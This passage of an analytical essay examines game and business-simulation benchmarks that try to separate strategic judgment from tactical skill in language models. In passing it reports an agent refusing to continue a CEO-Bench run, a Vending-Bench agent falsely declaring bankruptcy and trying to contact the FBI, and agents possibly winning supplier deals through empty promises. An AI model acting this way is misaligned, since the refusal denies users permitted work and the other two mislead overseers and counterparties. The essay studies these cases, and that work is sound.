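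The strategy a model pursues most often may not be the one it plays best. Sonnet 4.5 spent 65 per cent of its time pursuing science with the full report and 78 per cent with briefings, though Chen and colleagues suspect that it may be stronger at another strategy. MiniMax M2.5 with the full report mostly chose culture, but its best results came in the games where it mainly pursued diplomacy, in which it rated more than 150 points above the rules. There were only 15 of those games, and a player may turn to diplomacy because its position already favours it, so the result does not prove that MiniMax M2.5 should have chosen diplomacy more often. For a better test, Chen and colleagues propose loading the same saved position for every strategist and comparing what each one does next.

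### Decks and fatigue in Earthborne Rangers

Epoch AI's test is less controlled because the agent both makes the plan and carries it out, so the testers look for separate signs of how well it does each. The test uses Earthborne Rangers, a card-based board game about exploring a wilderness, which is obscure enough that models are unlikely to have memorised it in training. Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026) presented the first results in July. An agent plays the first five days of the game's campaign repeatedly, taking notes, and only the last few playthroughs count. There are 21 objectives, and one playthrough takes a person two to four hours.

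The player's main strategic decision is which 24-card deck to build before play starts. The strongest deck may allow twice the score of the weakest. A player combines one of four backgrounds, one of four specialties and one of two roles, which gives 32 broad types of deck. The agents tried few of them. Depending on the model, between half and all of the playthroughs meant for learning used a single type. Newer models did not explore more. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.1 tried four to five times as many decks as the later Opus 4.8.

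Epoch AI judges tactics by how much fatigue a player takes. Creatures and obstacles inflict fatigue on a player who does not deal with them first, and each point removes a card from the player's deck. The day ends when the deck is empty. An expert takes about 0.6 points of fatigue a round and so gets about 15 rounds out of a day. A player who moves at random takes 3.5 points a round and gets 5.3 rounds. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 both took 2.1 points a round and got 7.7 rounds. They were about halfway from random to expert in fatigue but only a quarter of the way in rounds, which players need to reach objectives. Epoch AI concluded that bad tactics limited the scores more than anything else.

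That conclusion is plausible, but the fatigue figures alone do not establish it, because fatigue also depends on the deck. A deck with efficient ways to neutralise creatures makes fatigue easier to avoid, so an agent with sound tactics and a poor deck could look tactically weak. In the Civilization V study, every agent has the same executor, but here both the deck and the play vary between agents.

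Giving the agent a strategy guide comes closer to an experiment. In the July report, Epoch AI gave the models all the advice that one experienced player could think of, and they achieved between 2 and 3.5 more objectives but remained far below the expert's 20. The guide contained tactical advice as well as a plan, so the result doesn't separate the two. If the guide had contained only a plan, the gain would measure how much better planning helps an agent that executes as these models do, and most of the remaining gap would be an execution shortfall.

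Epoch AI later replaced the guide and added a note to the report that the new one raises scores by more. According to Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)*, the page that documents the test, the new guide recommends a specific deck and lists the steps to follow for a high score. The July figures therefore understated how much these models could gain from good instructions. They may also have understated the value of a good plan, but a list of steps also helps with execution, so not all of the larger gain can count as strategic.

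The harness affected scores about as much as the first guide did. An agent that plays for this long has to compress its record of earlier events periodically to make room for new ones. Epoch AI tried two settings for how full the memory could get before this happened. With earlier compression, GPT-5.5 scored 13.3 percentage points better (2.8 of the 21 objectives), and Claude Fable 5 scored 11.9 points worse (2.5 objectives). A tester who used only one setting would have misjudged one of the two models by that much.

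### From flat scores to a banned card

The July report found almost no learning, with Gemini 3.1 Pro, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 scoring about the same after 30 playthroughs as at the start. Scores had risen modestly over the previous year, but only because newer models started with higher scores. Generality Labs, an outside auditor, examined the test that month and found that agents left contradictions in their notes and often recorded anecdotes instead of long-term strategies. It also criticised the test for not getting the models to perform as well as they could. Epoch AI accepted some of these points but declined to make agents reorganise their notes, because the test is partly meant to measure whether they do so unprompted.

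Over the summer, Epoch AI also recruited 15 people to play under similar conditions for up to 60 hours each, at $30 an hour. Two dropped out. The best human score is now a perfect 21.

GPT-6 Astra then got a perfect score on more than half its attempts by exploiting one overpowered card, according to Epoch AI's *Benjamin Ou*, a staff page that summarises the researcher's reports. The card lets a player avoid much of the work of managing fatigue and travelling efficiently. Earlier models had used it, but not to its full potential. Epoch AI banned the card on 22 September, after checking that the ban made no significant difference to the scores of several other leading models.

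Whether this was an exploit depends on what the test is for. Epoch AI wants to measure a model's general ability to learn unfamiliar tasks, and one trick is poor evidence of that. It also concedes that the approach was legitimate and that its best human player used the same card. GPT-6 Astra looks better if the episode is judged as a test of strategy. Building a deck is the highest-stakes decision in the game, and the model found a choice that removed most of the tactical difficulty, as good strategies often do. Once a model has found the card, though, further perfect scores add no information about either ability. The ban made the test a broader measure of play, but it also removed the most successful strategic choice any model had made in it.

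This episode also makes the fatigue figures harder to interpret. If one card can remove most of a player's fatigue, low fatigue may reflect a good deck rather than good tactics.

Models have since improved even without the card. Epoch AI reports that leading models now score above the median person on average and occasionally match the best person. To measure learning, it compares runs of ten playthroughs with runs of two, in which the agent has no time to practise. At the time of the July audit, the difference was negative or indistinguishable from zero. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 achieved five more objectives in one version of the test with ten playthroughs than with two, and other leading models gained two to three.

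Ou reports in *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans* that Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 were the first models to improve substantially over ten playthroughs. The earlier finding that AI does not get better at this game with practice was thus out of date within about five months.

A gain from practice can come from either level. The agent may be building better decks, taking less fatigue, or remembering where the objectives are. The public leaderboard shows only the total score, and since September Epoch AI has analysed deck variety and learning internally instead of publishing charts of them. The agent also rehearses the same five days eight times before the score counts. This is a "kind" learning environment, and success in it is weak evidence about decisions an agent can make only once.

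### Separate plans for separate domains

In a game like Civilization, research, armies, diplomacy and new buildings all draw on the same resources. Jin, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *SAGA* that a language model divides those resources badly when it writes one plan for everything, because an approaching army dominates the plan and slow investments such as granaries and marketplaces get too little. Their SAGA system has a central planner that writes a separate plan for each domain and passes it to one of six specialist controllers. In an emergency, the planner can rewrite the military plan without changing the building plan. Research and diplomacy goals stay in place for six turns at a time unless there is an emergency.

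Jin and colleagues tested SAGA on CivRealm, a benchmark that uses FreeCiv, a free counterpart of the Civilization games. They compared SAGA with five other planning systems, which they rebuilt to run on the same language model, Doubao-Seed-1.8, and the same set of controllers. Each system played ten games of 150 turns on one map against two computer opponents.

SAGA differed most clearly from the other five systems in early investment, finishing with an average of 16.3 buildings, compared with 7.5 for the best of the others. This was the only measure on which it was significantly ahead of all five. It also had the highest average score, at 60.7, but scores varied so much between games that its lead over the two strongest rivals, at 47.8 and 43.7, could be chance. It was level with the best rival in technology. Having more buildings should help later in a game, so stopping at turn 150 may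 understate their value, but these games cannot show whether they would help.

SAGA has better-informed controllers than the other systems as well as a different planner, although Jin and colleagues attribute the differences in results to the planner alone, saying that everything else was the same. Only SAGA's controllers receive short descriptions of what is near each unit or city, such as an enemy close by to the north-east. When Jin and colleagues removed these descriptions, SAGA's score fell to 45.3, slightly below that of the strongest rival. Its number of buildings fell to 10.3, still more than any rival had. Some of the advantage in buildings may therefore come from planning, but the higher score depends on information that also helps the controllers.

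SAGA's planner differs from others in several ways, and planning each domain separately is only one of them. Jin and colleagues removed three components in turn, but they never tested a version that wrote a single plan for all domains and kept everything else the same. The results are consistent with the idea that separate plans protect slow investments, but that idea hasn't been tested directly.

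Jin and colleagues tested SAGA without its six-turn cycle, in which it sets goals with deadlines and checks its progress against them. Without the cycle, the number of technologies fell from 13.4 to 5.9 and buildings from 16.3 to 5.9, while military strength did not fall. The planner abandoned lines of research halfway and switched production before buildings were finished. It could still react to threats but no longer stuck to a long-term strategy, which is about as clear a split between tactical skill and strategic judgment as these experiments provide. However, part of the strategy came from people, because the prompts for each role contain strategic advice that Jin and colleagues wrote.

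The other systems closed much of their gap with SAGA when all of them could learn between games. Jin and colleagues gave each system a module that reviews a finished game and writes advice for the next. Over five games, the scores of the two strongest rivals rose from 35 to 80 and from 31 to 81, while SAGA's rose from 57 to 90. Its lead over the better rival shrank from 22 points to 9. Each score comes from a single game in a noisy series, so the size of these changes is uncertain. The results still suggest that advice about mistakes in the last game can make up for much of a weaker planning system's disadvantage.

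### A plan its executor cannot use

Jin and colleagues also ran five games in a row on a map with few resources, using GPT-4o-mini, a much weaker model. SAGA scored 31, 37, 61, 37 and 35. In the last two games it built too many soldiers and neglected research. According to Jin and colleagues, the review after each game identified the problem and recommended a sound correction, but the planner did not reliably follow it. They conclude that a correct strategy helps only as much as the executor can carry it out. But the same weak model reviewed the games, made the plans and gave the orders, so the failure may have been in turning the advice into a plan rather than in executing the plan.

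The point still applies to the Civilization V study, where all the strategists used the same executor but it did not suit them equally. A language model has to guess what an offence weight of 75 will make the tactical layer do. The rule-based strategist is part of the same program as the tactical layer, and its developers have had years to fit the two together. A language model could choose a good strategy but use the controls badly, and its rating would drop as if the strategy had been bad. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their ratings mix the quality of a model's decisions with its skill at using the controls.

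Even perfect controls would leave a difficulty. Suppose a bold strategist and a cautious one each work with two executors (the scores are invented):

| | Skilled executor | Clumsy executor |
|---|---|---|
| **Bold strategist** | 80 | 40 |
| **Cautious strategist** | 65 | 55 |

A study that used only the clumsy executor would rate the cautious strategist 15 points higher, and one that used only the skilled executor would rate it 15 points lower. Both results would be correct for the executor tested. Using the same executor for every strategist removes differences in execution from the comparison, but testers have to repeat the comparison with at least one other executor to find out whether the better strategist is still better. The Civilization V study has only one tactical layer, so nobody knows whether its ranking of models would hold with another.

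A good strategist should also consider what its executor can do. If the bold strategist in the table knew that its executor was clumsy and pressed ahead anyway, the 40 would fairly count against its judgment. If it had no way of knowing, the 40 would mostly reflect bad luck in the pairing. The language models in Civilization V had some chance to learn what their executor could do, and they often changed the weights a little and watched how the program responded before going further. But they were learning the limits of somebody else's program. Only games in which the model also makes the moves can show whether it can choose plans that suit its own tactical strengths.

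## Whole games played between language models

Liam Wilkinson, who works on AI for governments at the Tony Blair Institute, had language models control every part of play in Civilization VI, the next game in the series, from choosing the strategy to founding cities and moving each unit. He had earlier written a quiz of 3,497 questions on British law and parliamentary procedure, on which GPT-5 scored 99 per cent. Wilkinson (2026) explains in *I Gave an AI a Civilization to Run. It Built a Nuke* that the quiz measured recall, and that he wanted to know whether a model could hold a goal across hundreds of decisions and notice when the world had changed. In his games a single model plays against the game's own computer players, while in most of the other contests below, models play each other.

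### The game against France

The model plays through 76 tools and sees no map. Each tool either returns a few lines of text about the game or carries out an order. One reports the turn, the treasury and current research. Another lists the model's own units, and only its output shows an enemy two tiles from a city.

Midway through one game, the agent was winning, with the dominant trade network, alliances on every border and a diplomatic victory within reach. But French culture had been spreading into every city on the map for a hundred turns, bringing France closer to a cultural victory. By the time the agent noticed, it had no peaceful way to stop France, and the tools it had built to respond did not work. It spent about fifty turns preparing a nuclear attack and destroyed Toulouse with two devices on turn 305. France still won by a different route from the one the agent was trying to block.

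The agent showed skill in carrying out the nuclear attack, which requires the right research, a supply of uranium, a special project and a way to deliver the bomb. A mistake at any stage wastes the work done on the others. The agent's worst errors were in what it monitored and where it put its resources. It overlooked one danger for a hundred turns, then put much of its resources into blocking one route to victory while France took another.

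Wilkinson calls the underlying problem the sensorium effect. An agent that perceives the world only through separate tool calls misses anything it doesn't query. In another game, the agent, playing India, built a dominant lead in science while France spread Catholicism across the map for 76 turns. The agent had tools for tracking religion and standing instructions to use them.

Andrews, Wilkinson and colleagues (2026) then measured the effect, in a paper that shares the name *CivBench* with the Civilization V study. They analysed 23 complete games by Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.5, which newer models have since overtaken. The models won three games, too few to rank them. A written guide advised the agents to check every player's progress towards victory every 20 turns, but they checked only every 30 to 75 turns. In all 20 defeats, a check would have exposed the threat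 at least 20 turns before the end. In eight of these, the agent made no check during the last 20 turns.

In the other 12 defeats, the agent did look and still lost. Failing to look in the closing stage therefore can't fully explain most of the defeats, although by then it may have been too late to stop the winner.

### Judgment or interface?

There is a good case that the interface is to blame for what the agent misses. A person playing Civilization VI takes in the map, the banners and the movement of armies without deciding to, while the agent has to request each piece of information separately, which takes time and uses memory. A strong strategist who had to play this way would miss things too.

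But the agents make thousands of tool calls in a game, so one more every 20 turns adds almost nothing to the total. Managers also learn about their company mostly from the reports they ask for, and choosing those reports is part of their job. If an agent had to work out for itself that a rival's culture might matter, not checking it would be a failure of strategic judgment.

The agents' guide included a warning that they would know only what they asked about, and it named the checks to make, so they did not have to work out what to check. An agent that skips those checks is failing to carry out somebody else's plan, which is closer to a failure of execution than of judgment. Games without the guide would be better evidence about judgment, but Andrews and colleagues have only 19 early development games from before the present set-up, and four of those reached a natural end.

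Testers could settle much of this by sending the victory report to the agent automatically in only half the games. If the agents won more often with the report, the interface had been holding them back. If they read the warnings and carried on as before, the fault would lie in their judgment. Andrews and colleagues suggest changes of this kind but have not tested them. In the Civilization V study, the strategist received a report every turn and the models still did no better than hand-written rules, so full information is evidently not enough.

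### Stating a plan and following it

The second failure is that agents often don't follow the plans they announce. The guide required a diary entry each turn, including concrete actions for the next five to ten turns. Andrews and colleagues tracked 142 of these commitments, such as "Found second city" and "Build campuses in new cities". With half credit for partial completion, the agents scored 58 per cent after ten turns. After 20 turns, they had still not carried out 27.5 per cent of the commitments and had only partly completed another 18.3 per cent. A language model did the labelling. One of the researchers independently labelled 100 of the commitments and agreed with the model on 92.

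Breaking some of the commitments may have been the right decision. An agent that promises a campus and then sees an army approaching should probably build walls instead, but the score would penalise it. The measure doesn't separate that agent from one that forgot its plan. The guide also required agents to write plans, so they may have written some entries just to meet that requirement.

Even so, the gap is a reason for caution when testing strategy by asking a model to describe one. In the equation that divides a loss between plan and execution, the plan is whatever guides the agent's moves, which may differ from what it writes in its diary. A model can write an excellent strategy document and then play with a much worse strategy or no strategy at all.

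### Sacrifice and deception in Blood on the Clocktower

Blood on the Clocktower is a party game like Mafia and Werewolf. A small evil team, led by a Demon, hides among a larger good team. The evil players know one another, but the good players don't know whom to trust. Every day all the players vote on whom to execute, and every night the Demon secretly kills someone. The good team wins by executing the Demon. Most players also have a special power, such as learning something about another player's identity.

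Patel (2026), in *The benchmark where AIs have to lie to win*, ran 386 games in which copies of one model made up the good team and copies of another made up the evil team. GPT-6 Astra, released in September, was the best model he tested. It rated about 430 Elo points above Claude Opus 4.6, the first flagship model of 2026, released in February, and Patel gives its win rate against Opus 4.6 as about 92 per cent.

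In one game Astra played the evil team against Claude Opus 5.5. Astra's Demon, Harper, claimed to be the Investigator, a good character who receives clues about who is evil. Harper's evil teammate Alex was the Baron, whose power does not depend on his staying alive. Alex privately suggested that Harper accuse him, since an Undertaker, a good character who learns the role of anyone the table executes, might then confirm the accusation. Harper did so, and the table executed Alex. The Undertaker announced that Alex had been the Baron and that Harper's information must be real. Harper became the most trusted player and went on killing until the evil team won.

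This plan has several marks of strategy. Alex could not come back, and the benefit came days later and depended on what the other players would believe. But the rules fixed the aim, and Alex also knew from them which power might confirm the story. The manoeuvre resembles a chess sacrifice, except that the opponents could have failed to draw the intended conclusion. It is also an old manoeuvre, which Mafia players call "bussing" a teammate, and the model may have read about it in training. Patel chose the game because it impressed him, so it shows what Astra can do but not how often such sacrifices fail.

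In a second example, a player gave up a lost position and built a new plan on her opponents' success. Opus 5.5 was playing evil, and the table had correctly identified its Demon. Another of its players, who would inherit the Demon's role if he died, joined the accusers instead of defending him. She proposed that if the game continued after his execution, the table should next execute the player who claimed to be the Saint. That player really was the Saint, and executing the Saint makes evil win at once. He accepted the deal because he expected the Demon's death to end the game.

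The rating combines skill at such deceptions with skill at seeing through them. *El benchmark donde las IA mienten para ganar* (Blanco, 2026), a summary of Patel's results, attributes OpenAI's advantage over Anthropic to the good role, where OpenAI's models are more sceptical of isolated evidence. The two companies' models are almost level when they play evil. Clocktower Radio, a separate ranking, gives two models nearly equal ratings, 1747 and 1743. The first wins 76 per cent of its games as good and 74 per cent as evil, while the second wins 88 per cent as good and 58 per cent as evil. These differences could be luck, since the models have played only 34 and 26 matches, but splitting results by role takes little effort and gives more information than the rating alone. The split does not separate planning from execution, because each role requires both.

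Patel also found that current models are limited in long-range strategy and reasoning. Elo ratings are relative, so they can't reveal a limit that all the models share. For example, if no model plans more than two days ahead, none will lose to a model that does.

### Building a deck and fighting with it

Slay the Spire, a single-player card game, clearly separates short-term decisions from long-term ones. *Claude Plays Slay the Spire 2*, an account of an evening watching a model play the sequel, describes each battle as a puzzle. The player draws a hand of cards, has limited energy to play them, and tries to do damage without dying. Between battles, the player picks a path across a branching map, adds cards to the deck and collects items that change how the deck works.

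Combat is mostly tactical, because the game shows what each enemy is about to do and the player sees a card's effect at once. Choosing a card for the deck is more strategic, because the card's value depends on enemies the player has yet to meet and on other cards the game may never offer. The choice is also hard to reverse, since the player gets few chances to remove a card. A card that helps win the next battle can hurt the player against a later boss if it is drawn in place of a better one.

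SpireClimb, Epoch AI's test of the two games, produced its first results in October. Ou and Chen (2026) report in *How well can AI play Slay the Spire?* that the best models win more than 90 per cent of games at the easiest setting and up to 20 per cent at the hardest. Months earlier, leading models could barely win.

A modest loss of strength in each battle could produce the whole drop from 90 to 20 per cent, because a run is a long chain of battles. Suppose a run has twenty battles and the player has the same independent chance of surviving each. Someone who wins 90 per cent of runs survives a battle 99.5 per cent of the time, while someone who wins 20 per cent survives 92 per cent of the time. Either a poorer deck or poorer card play could cause that difference, so the drop does not by itself show where tactical skill stops being enough and strategic judgment is needed.

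Because the two kinds of decision alternate, testers could easily separate them. They could compare the decks that different models build by saving them and having one combat program fight the same battles with each deck. To compare the fighting, they could give every model the same deck and battle.

### Choosing whom to practise against

In StarSkirmish, each language model has one hour to write a program, or bot, that plays StarCraft: Brood War in its place. The game is the predecessor of the one that AlphaStar mastered. During that hour the model can play practice games against bots written by people, read the logs and revise its code. In *StarSkirmish Bench v0.2*, McPheeters (2026) gave nine models five attempts each and scored the finished bots by their win rate against 13 fixed opponents. GPT-6 Astra came first, but its bots won only 7 per cent of their games against the three strongest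 opponents, which people had much longer than an hour to write.

The best predictor of a model's score was how many practice games it played against the seven strongest opponents. GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon started playing them early in the hour, while their bots were still losing. Three of the weaker models rarely or never played them. Each model chooses its own opponents and has only an hour, and early losses to a strong opponent bring no visible progress. Choosing such an opponent anyway is a small investment of time in later improvement, and the log records that choice separately from the quality of the code.

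The correlation has other possible explanations, though. A model that writes working code quickly has more time left for hard opponents, so practising against them may be a sign of programming skill. The practice opponents are also the same 13 bots that determine the score, so a bot developed against the strongest seven might do less well against strong bots it hasn't faced. With only nine models, even one exception matters, and Claude Fable 5.1 tied for third place, at 37 out of 100, after practising almost entirely against weaker bots. Assigning practice opponents at random would show how much the choice itself matters.

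The test's correlations with other benchmarks also suggest that it measures programming skill. Its ranking correlates only weakly with that of a widely used general index (a rank correlation of 0.26), but McPheeters found that it follows the ranking on a test of olympiad programming problems in C++, the language in which the models write their bots. A test of strategy that followed a programming test in this way would have weak discriminant validity.

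Results here also depend on the set-up. In the first version of the test, *StarSkirmish Bench* (2026), GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 were practically tied when all models ran in the same harness. Three weeks later, with each model in its own maker's harness and at its highest reasoning setting, Astra was clearly ahead. McPheeters had also changed the scoring, so we can't tell how much of the difference came from the harness.

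### Skill profiles from ten games

If one game mixes the two abilities, a collection of games might separate them. A model that does well in games that reward planning but badly in games that reward tactics would have a recognisable profile. *Schedule, Rank, Profile*, by Plomecka, Yan and colleagues (2026), describes the most ambitious attempt, Game Arena, which Google DeepMind runs with Kaggle, a platform for data-science competitions. It has hosted 147,015 matches between 39 models in ten games, including chess, checkers, poker, bargaining and a word-association game.

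To build the profiles, 15 researchers who know games well rated how much each game demands six abilities, including "search and planning" and "tactical and constraint reasoning", on a scale from 0 to 5. The raters skipped games they did not know, so each game received between three and 15 ratings. Plomecka and colleagues then calculated how far each model's expected score in a game lies above or below 50 per cent, multiplied that margin by the game's rating for an ability, and averaged the products over games and opponents. They rescaled the results for each ability so that the worst model gets 0 and the best gets 1.

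An invented example with two games shows the limits of this arithmetic. Raters give game A a 5 for planning and a 4 for tactics, and game B a 4 and a 5. A model scores 80 per cent in A and 60 per cent in B, so its margins are 0.3 and 0.1. Before rescaling, its planning score is (5 × 0.3 + 4 × 0.1) / 2 = 0.95, and its tactical score is (4 × 0.3 + 5 × 0.1) / 2 = 0.85. The model looks like a better planner than tactician only because it did better in A than in B. Even if it won in A purely by calculating well, its planning score would still be higher.

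A model's planning and tactics scores come from the same games, so they can differ only to the extent that raters gave those games different ratings for planning and tactics. A game with equal ratings adds the same amount to both scores, and if every game were rated that way, the two scores would be identical for every model. The calculation doesn't use individual moves, so a profile, like an Elo rating, reflects only results.

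The main example of contrasting profiles in the arena's first release is Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which had almost the same overall rating, 247 and 243. Opus 5 was better at most of the board games, while Sol won at bargaining and won 118 of their 200 poker games. The profiles reflect this, with Opus 5 ahead on planning, tactics and spatial reasoning and Sol ahead on beliefs, social reasoning and language. They show a real difference, concealed by the overall rating, between a model that is good at board games and one that is good at cards and negotiation. But Opus 5 led on both planning and tactics, so the profiles show no sign of a model that is strong at one and weak at the other.

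Differences in reasoning effort may explain part of the contrast. Opus 5 produced 1.7 to 2.9 times as much reasoning text per turn as Sol in the board games Opus 5 won, while Sol produced about twice as much as Opus 5 in poker and bargaining, where Sol did better. Repeating the matches with equal limits on reasoning would show how much of the contrast comes from ability and how much from each model's tendency to spend more effort on some games than others.

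### Card games made to order

Human ratings are a weak basis for a profile, and models' training data includes a great deal about chess and poker. *GENSTRAT* (Shadarevian, Ghods and colleagues, 2026) avoids both problems by using a program that generates two-player betting games. In one of these games, each player holds three hidden cards. Players bet, may pay to see one of the opponent's cards, draw again, and sometimes choose to press, hold or bluff before comparing hands. Twelve models played 40,412 matches across 50 such games.

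Shadarevian and colleagues measured each game's demands by simulation, without using any results from language models. The most relevant of their five measures is temporal contingency, which is high when the best action now depends on what happens later. Suppose raising gains 4 chips if later play goes one way and loses 2 if it goes the other, while checking gains 1 in both cases. The better choice depends on the later phases, so a player has to think about them before acting. If the two futures are equally likely, this dependence accounts for half the variation in the payoffs. If raising were always worth 2 chips more than checking, whatever came later, the measure would be zero.

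Temporal contingency separates strong models from weak ones better than the other measures do. The gap between the best and worst models is 1.8 chips a game in the third of games with the least temporal contingency, 3.0 in the middle third, and 5.0 in the top third. Part of the increase comes from higher stakes. On the eight games that Shadarevian and colleagues rate hardest overall, the gap is 1.7 times its size across all 50 games, but only 1.35 times after they adjust for how much each game's payoffs vary.

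Models also do better in different kinds of games. Gemma 4 31B, a fairly small model, does better when more information is private. These profiles are more informative than Game Arena's in one respect, because the generator can make many games that vary along each measure and the ratings don't depend on anyone's opinion of what a game requires.

The GENSTRAT ranking also predicted how models would do in six new games, including a board game, a market and a negotiation, even after Shadarevian and colleagues controlled for a ranking of general capability. This suggests that a separate measure of strategy could predict results that a general index misses. Whatever the ranking measures carries over to other games, at least to ones built with the same software.

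A high score on temporal contingency shows an impressive tactical skill, the ability to look several moves ahead when the rules are known and some cards are hidden, but it probably doesn't show strategic judgment in the full sense. The generator rejects any game that takes more than ten moves per player on average under random play, the rules are always known, and a model remembers nothing from one deal to the next. In 27 of the games, researchers could calculate perfect play exactly, and the leading models lost nothing against it. The same method could test more if the generator produced pairs of games that need equal amounts of calculation but differ in how long a commitment takes to bring a benefit. A model that did well at one kind of game and badly at the other would be much better evidence of two abilities than two weightings of the same ten results.

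## Simulated companies and clubs run over months or years

A simulated company can put weeks or months between a decision and its result, unlike a ten-move card game. Several tests now give an agent a business, some money and a long stretch of simulated time, and score it on what it has at the end. An agent can finish with a poor balance because it lacks coherence, which is the ability to keep facts, aims and commitments straight over a long task. It might forget what it ordered, for example. Poor judgment can also be the cause, as when an agent remembers everything but follows a bad plan to the end.

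### Easy tasks that fell apart

Backlund and Petersson (2025) designed *Vending-Bench* to test coherence by itself. They founded Andon Labs, which tests AI agents in simulated and real businesses. Their agent starts with $500, pays $2 a day for a vending machine, and has to find suppliers, order by email, restock the machine and set prices. None of this is hard on any given day. A run lasts up to 2,000 messages, and the agent sees only the last 30,000 tokens (word fragments) of its history, but it can keep notes.

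Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, with an average net worth of $2,218 over five runs. A person with no prior knowledge of the task reached $844 after playing for five hours. But Sonnet's worst run ended at $476, and every model eventually stopped selling in at least some of its runs.

In Sonnet's shortest run, the agent thought an order had arrived before it had, so it failed to restock the machine. It then misread the rule for bankruptcy and announced that the business was closed. When the $2 fee kept leaving its account, it tried to contact the FBI. It had only needed to check a delivery date and wait. Backlund and Petersson found no clear link between such breakdowns and when the model's memory filled up, so a larger memory might not have prevented them.

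Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* lasts a simulated year and scores models only on their bank balance. Suppliers may overcharge or go out of business, deliveries run late and customers demand refunds. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra led with an average of $15,515 over five runs. Claude Opus 5 had $11,182 and Claude Opus 4.7 had $10,937, a difference well within the margin of error.

The leading models no longer break down partway through the test. Andon Labs found that they use their tools at a steady rate all year and get good prices by bargaining persistently or finding better suppliers. The first version of the test mostly showed whether an agent could keep going. Now that the best agents can, more of the difference between them probably comes from how cheaply they buy.

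The agents still earn far less than they could. Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could earn roughly $63,000 in the year, according to Epoch AI, which republishes the results. GPT-6 Astra made about a quarter of that. The $63,000 is an estimate, not a human player's score, and the gap doesn't show whether the agents chose the wrong products, paid too much for them or restocked too slowly.

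### Haggling with simulated suppliers

In the original test, a language model wrote the suppliers' emails, and it may have been easier to persuade than a real wholesaler. Chen, Narasimhan and Liu (2026), in *CEO-BENCH*, object that such a supplier can reward an agent for unrealistic promises. For example, an agent might win a bulk discount by promising future orders that one vending machine could never sell. Its balance would rise even though no real wholesaler would have agreed to the deal, and a reader of the leaderboard would mistake skill at haggling for management skill.

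The criticism is plausible, and it matters more now that the leading agents stand out by getting good prices. But it comes from the designers of a rival test, who give no figure for how much of the scores such deals explain. Andon Labs has also made the suppliers tougher since the first version. Testers could settle the question by giving every agent the same fixed price list. If GPT-6 Astra still led, haggling would not explain its lead.

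### Five hundred days at NovaMind

CEO-Bench comes from Princeton, not the team behind the Civilization V study. Its simulation relies mostly on equations rather than conversation. The agent runs NovaMind, a fictional company that sells software subscriptions. The company starts with $1 million and no customers, and goes bankrupt if its cash falls below zero. The agent's score is the company's cash after 500 days. The agent writes Python programs that call 34 tools and query a database of 19 tables. It sets prices, buys advertising, funds research, adds server capacity and negotiates with large customers.

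The market has 26 groups of customers, some of which the agent can find only by paying for market research. Each customer has a hidden budget and a hidden minimum standard of quality, which rises with the price. When a bill comes due, the customer stays if the product seems good enough for the money, switches to a better plan if there is one, or cancels. The agent sees cancellations, support tickets and complaints, but never sees directly how satisfied customers are. Customers' tastes also drift, the economy goes through cycles, and rivals improve their products.

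Negotiations with business customers follow a formula too. A buyer who would pay at most $50 a seat might open at $30, then offer $40 and then $45, halving the gap to the limit each time (the figures are invented). Replies can take days, and a buyer eventually stops answering. An agent can therefore get a good price by being patient and inferring the buyer's limit, but not by making empty promises.

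### One decision and its late consequence

In simplified form, NovaMind's growth depends on this formula:

expected new prospects = reputation × room left in the market × economic conditions × (effect of advertising + referrals)

The full version adds factors for the season, sudden surges in demand and reactions to the agent's social media posts. Because the factors are multiplied together, a damaged reputation reduces the return on all later advertising.

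Suppose the agent doubles its advertising in week 10 but adds no server capacity. It pays for the ads at once, and new customers arrive over the following days. The extra users overload the servers, which makes the product worse for everybody. One existing customer needs a quality of 60 at her price and has been getting 65 (these figures are also invented). The overload lowers the quality to 62, so she stays. Then a rival improves its product, she comes to expect 64, and she cancels when her next bill arrives. She would have stayed if only the overload or only the rival's improvement had happened.

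Her cancellation also damages NovaMind's reputation in her own group and in related ones. If many customers leave and reputation falls by a fifth, the same advertising brings in a fifth fewer prospects. By then it may be week 16, and the agent sees falling revenue, disappointing results from advertising and news of a rival. It has to work out that the capacity it failed to buy in week 10 is part of the cause.

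The agent could respond by improving the product for everyone, but rivals copy general improvements. At their next launch, they can match between a fifth and a half of the agent's gain, so a 10-point improvement may soon leave it only 5 to 8 points ahead. Improvements made for one customer group are harder to copy. The agent therefore has to decide whether to serve everyone adequately or a few groups very well, and it learns only much later whether it was right. This is a strategic choice by most of the criteria used here, although the agent can change its development budget every week.

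### The models against a script

The main results cover ten models, with three runs each. Five went bankrupt in every run. Only two finished any run with more than the $1 million they started with. Claude Opus 4.8 finished its best run with $27.8 million, and GPT-5.5 finished its best with $21.3 million. Chen and colleagues tested Claude Fable 5 separately, and it reached $12.6 million in its best run.

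An earlier version of the study credited Fable 5 with $47.15 million, but that figure did not measure Fable 5 alone. According to The Decoder's *Only three AI models finished above starting capital*, one of Fable 5's runs stopped because the model refused to continue, and Opus 4.8 handled some of the requests in the other two.

For comparison, Chen and colleagues wrote a script that follows fixed rules and uses no language model. It charges $12, $25 and $55 for its three plans and serves a single customer group. It spends $6,000 a day improving the product for that group and $750 a day advertising to it, and stops both if cash falls to $100,000. Once a week it adjusts server capacity to recent use. It does no market research and never negotiates. The script finished with $15.76 million, more than every model except Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 in their best runs.

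Even GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 probably average less than the script. GPT-5.5 went bankrupt in two of its three runs, so its average is about $7.1 million. According to The Decoder, no model except Fable 5 finished above the starting sum of $1 million more than once. Opus 4.8's other two runs therefore ended at $1 million or less, which puts its average at no more than about $9.9 million.

However, the script had two advantages that the models lacked. Chen and colleagues tried 24 combinations of prices, customers and spending in the same simulated market that the models faced, and reported the best. The script also had the best advertising channel for its customers built in, while the models had to work this out from sales records. A fairer baseline would use settings chosen in one simulated market, run in others, and have no built-in information about the channels.

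Even with those advantages, the script's success is a problem for a test of adaptation. Chen and colleagues designed a changing market so that agents would have to keep revising their strategy. Yet a company that chose one group of customers on the first day and never reconsidered did better than most agents that could change everything every week, which suggests that a good initial choice helped more in this market than many poor revisions.

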